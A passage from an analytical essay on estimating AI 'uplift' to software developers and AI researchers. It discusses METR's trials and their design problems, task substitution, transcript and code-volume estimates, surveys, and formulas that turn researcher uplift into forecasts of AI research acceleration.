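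A trial with assigned tasks also can't measure how AI changes which work people choose, although some of METR's developers reported such changes. Researchers can recover some of the realism by asking developers to list everything they plan to do, then picking tasks from the list. The developers then work on familiar code, but they could still leave tasks off the list.

### Short, well-paid sessions

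The short, better-paid experiments on METR's list of remedies should attract more people, since a day without AI is easier to accept than several months. If the session has a fixed length, people also have less reason to avoid the no-AI condition, because they work the same hours either way, though the work can be more tedious without AI.

So researchers could probably keep a no-AI group for set tasks even after people refuse to join one for their own work. The group would probably cost more per hour, because participants don't need the result of a set task and only the pay makes the day worthwhile for them. At $150 an hour, an eight-hour session costs $1,200 per person, or $60,000 for 50 people.

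If participants bring their own tasks instead, they can still withhold the one best suited to AI by saving it for the day after the session.

A short session also leaves out long projects, where agents may now save the most time. Parrott and Shipper report that Fable 5.1 ran for days at a time on coding challenges. Researchers could include such projects by limiting active hours but not elapsed time. A participant could then spread eight active hours over a week while an agent worked in between, but researchers would have less control over whether people used other AI tools that week.

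### Assigning whole people

METR's pilot assigned each participant to one model. This is the obvious choice when there is only one task, since nobody can do it afresh twice. In trials of people's own work, METR has noted that assigning each person to one condition for all their tasks reduces task withholding, but also reduces enrolment and precision.

A developer who can't use AI for a month gains little by holding back a task, since they would have to do it by hand anyway or wait until the month is over. But if people choose their tasks after learning their condition, the no-AI group may put off its longest work while the AI group takes on more of it, making the comparison unfair even for the tasks that people did. Researchers would need to have people commit to their tasks before learning their condition.

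Enrolment is harder when researchers randomize people rather than tasks, because each participant has an even chance of doing all their tasks without AI instead of doing about half of them that way. Someone with a deadline may refuse that risk even though the average number of tasks done without AI is the same. Some who enrol will leave when they learn that they can't use AI, but researchers can at least count them. If 10 of 50 people leave the no-AI group and nobody leaves the AI group, researchers can calculate Lee bounds by trimming 20% of the AI group.

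Randomizing developers instead of tasks can greatly reduce precision. Suppose 57 developers do 800 tasks, about as many as in METR's second trial. Suppose also that the standard deviation of log time is 0.5 between developers and 0.8 between tasks by the same developer, and that AI has the same proportional effect on everyone. Randomizing tasks and comparing each developer only with themselves gives a margin of error of a factor of about 1.12 in either direction. Randomizing developers gives a factor of about 1.33, and reducing that to 1.12 would take about 370 developers. Measuring everyone's speed on a few tasks before assignment would recover some of the lost precision.

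More people would presumably agree to work for a month with last year's AI than with none, but the trial would then measure only how much the newer model raises productivity over the older one.

### Other comparisons of people working with AI

Researchers can compare people working with AI to several other things:

| People with current AI compared with | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
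| Recorded or estimated times without AI | Uplift over no AI | Old tasks become too easy, and estimates can be wrong |
| People with an older model | Progress between models | The tasks may suit the newer model |
| The same AI working alone | What the person adds | The answer depends on the person's skill |
| Less skilled people with the same AI | How much expertise still matters | Less skilled people may get help from experts |

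The first of these doesn't require anyone to do new work without AI. METR and others timed people on software tasks when working by hand was still normal, and researchers could now give the same tasks to people with AI. But many of those tasks are now easy enough for AI to do alone, and some solutions may have ended up in the models' training data. For newer tasks, an engineer would have to estimate how long the work would take without AI, and any error in that estimate would change the speed factor by the same proportion. For example, if a task takes four hours with AI and the engineer estimates 80 hours without it, the speed factor is 20×, but if the task would really have taken 40 hours, the correct factor is 10×.

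Comparing people who use an AI model with the model alone is especially useful for a task like METR's. Suppose people with AI cut the script's running time to 30 minutes in eight hours, and the model alone cuts it to 32. The people would have added very little, and a speed factor based on their active hours would be a poor guide to how quickly the work could get done.

Researchers could also randomize how many hours a person spends on the task. If the script runs in 34 minutes after one hour of a person's work and in 30 minutes after eight, the extra seven hours cut its runtime by four minutes. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether an extra hour of human work is becoming more or less valuable.

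## What can surveys and work records show without a control group?

Even a short, well-paid trial needs participants who will accept whichever tool they are randomly assigned. Surveys and work records don't, so researchers can use them to study people who would refuse to join a trial and tasks that developers would withhold from one. But nobody observes how long that work would have taken without AI, so the worker, an outside judge or a researcher with an economic model has to estimate it. Researchers also have to choose which work to count, because people take on different tasks once they have AI.

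### Old tasks, new tasks and value

METR's note on task substitution separates three measures of uplift. Old tasks are the tasks a person would do on a typical day before AI was available. New tasks are the tasks they choose once AI is available, whether or not they use it for all of them.

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks.
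- Uplift in value is the value of the person's output with AI divided by its value before AI, after they have rearranged their work.

Under some assumptions, the three have a fixed order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

In METR's example, a software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

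The old tasks took eight hours and would take six with AI, an uplift of 33%. The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would take 12 without it, an uplift of 50%. METR supposes that a day's work is worth the square root of (documents × pull requests), so a balance of the two is worth more than a lot of one. That value rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

The three measures move apart when AI helps more. In METR's second case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it:

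| | Pull requests 2× as fast | Pull requests 5× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% (1.33×) | +67% (1.67×) |
| Uplift in value | +41% (1.41×) | +124% (2.24×) |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% (1.5×) | +200% (3×) |

The first case shows why the order holds. With AI, the engineer could repeat the old mix of work in six hours and use the other two to do a third more of everything. Value must therefore rise by at least a third, and by more if a different mix is better. Without AI, the engineer could have produced two-thirds of the new mix in eight hours but chose the old mix instead. The old output must therefore have been worth at least two-thirds of the new output, so value can't have risen by more than half.

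This reasoning assumes that people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI speeds up each task. Cunningham and Whitfill also assume that doing 10% more of every task produces 10% more value. Their proof adapts economists' work on the cost of living, replacing goods with tasks and money with hours.

Mistaken beliefs can reverse the order. Suppose the engineer in the first case wrongly thinks that AI speeds up documents, and switches to six documents and four pull requests a day. This work takes eight hours with AI and would take ten without it, so the uplift on new tasks is 25%, less than the 33% for old tasks, and value rises by only 22%. METR gives other reasons the order might fail, for example that people may use AI on a task mainly to get better at using it, and that employers find it hard to reward people for exactly the output they want.

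### Work that people do only because AI makes it cheap

Uplift on new tasks can exceed the gain in value by any amount. Cunningham and Whitfill use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people would never have done without AI but do often once AI makes it quick. One of the two began building personal apps when a Claude model could produce a working one in a single attempt. An app that would once have taken months now takes minutes, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him.

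A few tasks with very large speedups can dominate an average. In its survey report, METR describes an academic who spends a tenth of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work, the uplift on new tasks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9×, though the academic's research may hardly have changed.

Grouping tasks into broad categories can hide this substitution. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that use of the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for kinds of work that account for 11% of wages, and that it cut the time for the requests they studied by 80% (5×). Multiplying 0.11 by the logarithm of 5 gives roughly 17%. METR thinks this estimate is probably too high, although it might seem to be a lower limit because the 11% comes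 from the work people did before AI. METR's reason is that the 5× applies to the requests people chose to send. A translator might save that much time on the paragraphs they give to Claude and much less on the rest of the job.

### Which mix of tasks did METR's trials measure?

The tasks in METR's two developer trials plausibly lie between the old mix of tasks and the new one. When developers chose a task, they didn't know whether they could use AI on it, so they had reason to plan for a time between how long it would take with AI and how long it would take without it.

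In METR's second case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, or three hours on average if working with and without AI are equally likely. A document takes one hour either way. An engineer who planned around the three-hour average, and still split the time evenly between pull requests and documents, would submit three documents for every pull request. Those four tasks take eight hours without AI and four with it, a speed factor of 2×, which is between the 1.67× for old tasks and the 3× for new ones.

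It is also slightly below the 2.24× gain in value, but a trial's result could exceed that gain. If the engineer thought pull requests were worth writing if they took three hours but not if they took five, the trial would include many tasks that the engineer would not have done before AI. Task withholding has the opposite effect, because developers leave out work they would do only with AI, so the remaining tasks are more like the mix they did before AI.

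METR thinks the difference mattered less in its first trial because developers did not yet seem to be changing their tasks in response to AI, as some were by the second trial.

### Estimating time savings from transcripts

Transcripts of people's sessions with coding agents contain only tasks on which people used AI, so they have the opposite gap from METR's second trial.

In a February 2026 study for METR, Amy Deng analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. To estimate the time each person spent with AI, Deng divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once, even if the person was running several sessions.

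One language model summarized each session, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful results without AI. Deng told the second model to count no time for failed or abandoned work, or for setting up agents. Dividing this estimate by the time taken with AI gave ratios between about 1.5× and 13×, depending on the person.

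Deng checked the model's estimates against 34 estimates by staff. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and the two sets were strongly correlated (0.83 on a log scale). Most of the model's estimates were longer. When several staff members estimated their own time savings for a few days' work, they all gave lower figures than Deng had for them.

Deng calls the results a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive these people were. Besides the model's tendency to give long estimates, there are three main reasons:

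- **Specialization.** Staff tend to do work they are good at, so they would have finished it faster by hand than a typical experienced engineer.
- **Substitution.** One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them would not have happened without AI. These made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If they were worthless, a time saving of 4× would correspond to only 2.1× as much useful work.
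- **Other work.** Someone who codes with AI for four hours at 4× and spends four hours in meetings has an overall uplift of 2.5×.

The last figure also depends on the mix of tasks, since it assumes that coding takes up half the day with AI. If coding took up half the day before AI, the same speedup would shorten an eight-hour day to five hours, an uplift of only 1.6×. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, treats this as a general problem, because a calculation based on how people spend their time gives different answers depending on whether it uses their time before or after they have AI.

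The bound is soft because some errors could make the figures too low. Deng did not study the staff's use of AI through chat windows, where the savings might have been larger, though Deng thinks this unlikely. A single message counts as ten minutes of work even if it took one minute. But if someone reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing, that time isn't counted, which would make the figures too high.

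The person with the highest time saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. With seven people, Deng could not show that running agents in parallel caused the larger savings, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable. But METR's trial had developers work on one task at a time, so Deng suspects the trial understated what AI could do for people who run agents in parallel.

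### Estimating effort from the history of Codex

Epoch AI, a research group, adapted Deng's method to study 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would take an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each contributor on each day:

| Quarter | Days with contributions | 12 hours of work or more | 24 hours or more |
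|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The data for the first and last quarters are incomplete. A contributor who works on the project on two days in a quarter adds two days to the table. The 2.0% in spring 2025 represents only two days of work, but the rise from late 2025 is based on far more data.

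No one could do 24 hours of unassisted work in an ordinary working day, so the growing number of days with that much estimated work suggests that AI is saving more time. But Epoch did not know how many hours people worked, so it could not calculate a speed factor. Even in the latest quarter, three-quarters of the days contained less than 12 hours of estimated work.

The three models ranked the pull requests in nearly the same order by time required, but their time estimates differed. For the typical pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimate were twice the true time, the days in the last column would represent 12 hours of work rather than 24. A constant error would not create the upward trend. But if AI has made code longer and the models' estimates depend partly on code length, some of the trend could reflect longer code rather than more work.

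The dates are uncertain too, because Epoch spread each pull request's hours over the days when its author saved code changes. If a contributor worked for three days but saved everything on the third, all the hours would count towards that day.

Epoch calls its estimates an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently. Deng's check against 34 human estimates doesn't validate Epoch's numbers, since Epoch's models used code changes rather than transcripts.

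### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The sample included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working 3× as fast on their tasks. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4× to 2×:

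- How many months would it have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The answers for value were lower, as METR expected they would be if people had taken on more low-value tasks. METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger, given examples like the academic's website.

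The survey's respondents may not represent technical workers in general. METR recruited people through GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views on AI. About 70% of respondents received payment, averaging $200.

METR checked whether each person's answers were consistent. It removed ten of the original 359 responses because they had many problems, and about a third of responses had no flags. The different measures of value were moderately correlated, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers about months and those about the fraction of value. These should have matched, since someone who would need two months to do one month's work would produce half as much in a month.

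Consistent survey answers can still be wrong. Respondents recalled a value gain of 1.3× for March 2025. Developers in METR's first trial had expected a speedup close to that at around the same time, but AI slowed them down. The median answer to the same survey question was 2× for March 2026 and 2.5× as a forecast for March 2027. The increase could reflect better tools, but people's memories of how useful AI was a year earlier may also have changed.

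METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have answered more carefully because they knew about the first trial, but they may also have overcorrected or done different work than other groups. METR read the seven responses that gave at least 10× on two or more value questions. It found public work by only two of these people and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It thought a third person had agents doing an impressive amount of work, but doubted that the value had risen as much as the quantity.

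The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. This is consistent with a large productivity gain, but METR considers it weak evidence. Some respondents offered more than their entire salary, which an AI model had estimated from their employer and location. Employees also don't receive most of the value of their extra output, so their answers may depend more on how much they would dislike working without AI. METR suggests making the choice real by taking AI away from some respondents for a month, much like the trial described earlier in which developers name a price for giving it up.

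Surveys inside AI companies can reach people who would be hard to recruit for a trial. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced 4× as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should reduce the effect of new, low-value tasks. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the true gain was probably somewhat lower and that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

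METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It now recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the value employees produce. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that an outside group run such surveys, ideally in the same way at every AI company.

### Inferring uplift from the amount of code

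Thomas Kwa's estimate for Anthropic starts from the eightfold rise in lines of code merged per contributor per day between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Kwa assumes that research output depends on code and on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, in this way:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, the researcher uplift is:

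U = M^β

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding, so the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83×. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. It would be 1.9× if researchers spent 30% of their time coding and 4.3× if they spent 70%, and it exceeds 2× only if they spent more than a third.

The formula also assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. Kwa tests others by varying the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can take the place of the other:

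| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup needed for 8× the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 (the formula above) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The uplift hardly changes because the size of the coding speedup and the time spent coding have nearly offsetting effects. If extra code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to produce 8× the code. If it can't, they will spend less time coding, so producing that much code requires an enormous speedup. Kwa considers the first row implausible because it implies that researchers now spend almost no time coding. The effects cancel most closely when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to the 8× figure.

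AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code. When Kwa assumes a much smaller speedup for important code, the estimated uplift falls to between 2.33× and 2.66×.

The estimated uplift falls further if AI writes more lines to do the same job. Among ten developers in METR's first trial who completed tasks in both conditions, allowing AI multiplied the lines of code added by between 1.22 and 2.57. Kwa's central estimate is 1.83. Dividing the 8× figure for code output by 1.83 gives 4.4×, which lowers the uplift to between 1.84× and 2.08×.

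Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase. Code output per person at Anthropic had reached 2.5× its earlier level by late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code. It then rose to 5.8× and 8× over the next two quarters, and the newer models didn't seem much wordier to Kwa.

Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR do work such as building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The model allows for extra code being worth less, but it assumes that researchers divide their time in the best way for their research, and they might write more code because it has become fun.

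Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Nate Rush, who worked on both developer trials, finds a 2× uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one measure. Rush suggests that if code were 1.5× as wordy and about half of it had very little value, the real increase would be closer to 2.5×. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6×.

Kwa still thinks the uplift is probably above 2×, with about 2.5× as a reasonable central estimate. One reason is that the calculation assumes AI doesn't speed up other work. If AI made that work 1.3× as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83× to 3.22×. Another is that the true figure could be much lower only if AI enormously sped up a small amount of unimportant code and almost nothing else. Kwa finds this implausible, partly because METR's survey respondents reported gains of around 2× and developers refused to work without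 AI. The argument therefore relies in part on the same self-reports and avoidance that make uplift hard to measure.

### How much extra code becomes finished work?

Records from other companies suggest that AI increases coding activity more than it increases the amount of software that reaches users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180%, compared with developers who didn't use them. Projects increased by about 50% and releases by 30%. If coding was half the job, Kwa's formula would convert a 180% increase in code to an uplift of 1.7×, whereas releases rose only 1.3×. However, releases aren't a direct measure of value, and software companies may have different bottlenecks from research laboratories.

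Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a likely reason in the work records of 718 firms, which adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Anthropic has also said that human code review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code.

Counting merged pull requests instead of lines of code avoids rewarding wordy code but can miss real gains. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied 297 developers who lost access to Fable 5 during its 19-day suspension. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had the model (−1.4 to +4.3). But they were already merging about 93% of their pull requests that quickly before Fable 5 came out, so there was little room for improvement.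 In a sample of pull requests from the study, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them, so a merge was rarely a sign that someone else valued the work. The developers also had other AI models during the suspension, so the result doesn't measure uplift over working without AI.

Workload can also distort the results, because engineers may use Copilot more in busy weeks, when they get more of everything done. To account for this, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, compared weeks with similar amounts of coding time. Engineers completed more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot more, but the increase levelled off at heavy use.

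Anthropic's internal records could resolve some of the questions about Kwa's estimate, such as how much of the new code is useful. METR saw internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Which estimates can serve as upper limits?

If METR's second trial gives a lower limit on uplift, an upper limit from surveys or work records would help show how much the tasks missing from the trial could affect the estimate.

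Deng's transcript figures are the best candidates for upper limits on uplift, since most of the known errors make them too high. Each is a rough upper limit on one METR employee's gain. Epoch's estimates may be an upper limit on the time Codex contributors saved, but without knowing how many hours they worked, we can't calculate a speed factor to compare with a trial's.

The survey's 3× for speed would be an upper limit on the gain in value if people had accurately estimated how long their new tasks would take without AI. But they were guessing, and although developers in METR's first trial guessed too high, others could guess too low. The survey's 1.4× to 2× is a direct estimate of the gain in value, and there is no reason to treat either end as a limit. Kwa's 2.83× leaves out any speedup in work other than coding, so it isn't an upper limit either.

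Even the transcript figures can't simply be combined with METR's trial estimates to form a range, because the two methods covered different people at different times. Researchers would need to use both methods on the same people, which they could do if developers kept a list of all their tasks and saved transcripts of the ones they withheld from the trial.

For example, suppose the trial shows that a developer's submitted tasks would take 60 hours without AI and 50 with it, a speed factor of 1.2×. The developer does the withheld tasks in 20 hours with AI, and a judge that tends to overestimate puts them at 120 hours without it. All the tasks together would then take at most 180 hours without AI, compared with 70 with it, so the overall speed factor would be at most about 2.6×. It would be at least 1.2× if AI helps at least as much on the withheld tasks as on the submitted ones. If the developer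 chose the tasks well, the gain in value would also be at most about 2.6×, but it could be less than 1.2×, because some of the tasks might not have been worth doing without AI.

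## What do forecasts of AI-accelerated research need from uplift estimates?

Forecasters want to know how much AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and whether that speedup will grow. A trial with developers measures something much narrower, which is the time AI saves on the tasks they submit. Getting from the trial to the forecast takes six steps, and each needs an assumption:

| Step | Assumption | How it could fail |
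|---|---|---|
| From submitted tasks to all tasks | AI helps equally with the missing work, or researchers can correct for the difference | Developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most |
| From time saved to value | People spend the saved time on equally useful work | They build things that weren't worth building by hand |
| From open-source developers to AI laboratory staff | Both groups gain equally | Laboratory staff have newer models and different work |
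| From researchers' output to research progress | Forecasters know how progress depends on labour and on computing power | Experiments have to wait for computers |
| From research progress to AI progress | Forecasters know how much progress comes from larger training runs | That share changes over time |
| From the present to the future | Uplift continues on its measured trend | Avoidance distorts the trend, or new ideas get harder to find |

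Staff at AI labs may gain more than open-source developers because they can use models the public doesn't have yet. They may also rely on AI as heavily as the developers who refused to join METR's second trial. But much of their work isn't coding, and Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

Brinsa also reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. A trial based on a list of planned tasks could miss this benefit, since people wouldn't have listed the experiments they expected to skip.

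Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses the term "serial labour acceleration" for the kind of uplift that matters most to a forecast. It is the X at which a company would be equally happy with its AI tools or with staff who had no AI tools but did everything X times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Hiring X times as many people would help much less. A coding speedup is also different, because it leaves out the rest of the job.

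### From researcher uplift to research acceleration

Faster researchers still need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas. Greenblatt's rough formula for combining the two is:

research acceleration = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour is the factor by which researchers have sped up, and compute is the factor by which computing power for experiments has grown. Doubling both makes research twice as fast, while doubling labour alone makes it 1.46× as fast.

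The next table keeps compute fixed and tries three exponents for labour. Greenblatt prefers 0.55 but considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Researcher uplift | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04× (new developers in METR's second trial) | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.03× |
| 2.83× (Kwa's calculation for Anthropic) | 1.37× | 1.77× | 2.07× |
| 3.52× | 1.46× | 2.00× | 2.41× |
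| Uplift needed for 2× research | 10.1× | 3.5× | 2.7× |

The formula also assumes that researchers can always make up for limited compute by working faster. If experiments are a stricter bottleneck, research acceleration levels off no matter how fast people work. Greenblatt thinks the formula is roughly right for increases of less than 30×.

Better research is only one source of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't speed up in this model:

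acceleration of AI progress = ⅔ × research acceleration + ⅓

An uplift of 2.83× then speeds up AI progress by only 1.51×, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of about 5.3×. Kwa leaves out this last step, so he puts the uplift needed for a doubling at 3.52×.

Kwa says that compute is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.52×, research would go 5.1× as fast. Only a factor of two would come directly from AI assistance, so a forecaster who knew the uplift exactly would still need a forecast of compute.

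### How much of a forecast depends on uplift?

With compute fixed and an exponent of 0.55, a research programme that would last four years at the old pace would take 3.9 years with an uplift of 1.04×, 2.3 years with 2.83× and 2.0 years with 3.52×. Uncertainty about uplift alone therefore spreads the finishing date over almost two years. With uplift held at 2.83×, raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 shortens the programme from 2.9 years to 1.9.

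Uplift matters more than the exponent in this comparison because the range includes 1.04×, an estimate for open-source developers that excludes the tasks they withheld. A forecaster might instead use only the estimates for Anthropic, which range from 1.84× if AI code is wordier to 2.83× if it isn't. Uplift would then account for a spread of about seven months, less than the exponent does.

Uplift also affects forecasts because it is evidence of how capable today's models are. Greenblatt's best guess for the uplift from Anthropic's Mythos Preview was 1.55×, and his median forecast put AI that could automate coding four years away. If he believed the uplift was 4×, he would shorten that to about 1.3 years. He would do so mostly because he would conclude that AI was closer to automating coding than he had thought, and less because he would expect faster progress.

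### A flat trend can hide rising uplift

Forecasters need several estimates over time to project future uplift. The trend can be correct even if every estimate is too low, as long as each is too low by the same proportion. For example, if true speed factors of 1.5×, 3× and 6× are estimated as 1.2×, 2.4× and 4.8×, uplift doubles each time in both series. But participants probably become less willing to work without AI as the tools improve, so the proportion may not stay the same.

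Suppose developers withhold any task that AI would make at least 3× as fast. As the tools improve, more tasks cross that line and leave the trial. Here is an invented series, using averages of log times and Greenblatt's formula with compute fixed:

| Trial | Tasks withheld | Measured speed factor | Speed factor on withheld tasks | True speed factor | Research acceleration from measured factor | Research acceleration from true factor |
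|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 1.2× | | 1.2× | 1.11× | 1.11× |
| Second | 20% | 1.2× | 3× | 1.4× | 1.11× | 1.22× |
| Third | 40% | 1.2× | 5× | 2.1× | 1.11× | 1.51× |
| Fourth | 60% | 1.2× | 8× | 3.7× | 1.11× | 2.07× |

A forecaster who saw only the measured factors would conclude that the tools had stopped improving, even though AI would have doubled the speed of research by the fourth trial. Under this rule, the measured factor would stay below 3× however good the tools became.

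Fixing the problem partway through would distort the trend in the other direction. If researchers raised the pay in the fourth trial and developers submitted all their tasks, the measured factor would jump from 1.2× to 3.7×, even though much of that increase had happened earlier. Researchers would need to run the old and new designs side by side at least once to tell how much of the jump came from better tools and how much from developers submitting more of their tasks.

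### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Forecasters can skip the first steps by measuring how fast a company's models improve, which doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR tried this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic had invited the review as it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

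Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The work involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR saw scores for unreleased models but didn't test those models itself.

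The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× (1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

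The interval in the first row covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well, so the second row is a better guide to the uncertainty. METR says the figure in the third row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

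Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3× or 3×. The public can't check some of their evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers speed up.

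The result depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the released models alone could fit a single jump with the arrival of Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make that explanation hard to defend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63× the earlier rate also fits METR's graph well. If that fit is right, a forecast that assumes 1.9× counts part of a one-time gain as a lasting increase in speed.

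The index is also a limited measure of research progress. Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on many of its benchmarks, and good scores on well-specified tasks may not carry over to open-ended work. A later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

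### Was AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. At 1.9× its old rate, Anthropic makes an extra 0.9 years of progress each year, measured at the old pace. If AI caused 80% of that extra progress, Anthropic would progress at about 1.18× its old rate without AI. Holland's problem applies here to a company instead of a task. Nobody can observe Anthropic without AI in 2026, so the 80% depends on a judgment about what would have happened.

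METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the apparent acceleration, but other explanations are harder to rule out. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before then, so a return to normal would look like acceleration.

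New training methods can also speed up progress on a capability index, whether or not AI helped to develop them. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models appeared in 2024, so they can't easily explain a change that began in October 2025.

If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that accounting for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

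Whether 80% or 44% is the better figure depends on the question. If Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers faster, the computers' contribution is part of AI's total effect. A government deciding whether to limit AI assistance or computers would want a separate estimate of each one's contribution. Tadepalli assumes that compute grew with uplift but has no direct record of how Anthropic allocated its compute.

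Other AI companies can't serve as a no-AI comparison group, because their researchers use AI too. A company could give a new internal model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before everyone else. That would measure the benefit of the new model over the previous one. But because teams share code and discoveries, the comparison would miss some of the effect on the whole company.

Better records would narrow the possibilities. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track researcher headcount, how researchers spend their time, how compute is distributed, and how much of the research budget goes to equipment rather than people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on compute allocation and on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI.

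### Working backwards to researcher uplift

Greenblatt's formulas can also be used in reverse, to estimate uplift from the speed of AI progress. This assumes that the index tracks AI progress, that AI caused all of the acceleration, and that compute for experiments grew no faster than before.

| Acceleration of AI progress | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.3× |
| 1.4× | 2.4× |
| 1.9× | 4.7× |
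| 2.9× | 12× |

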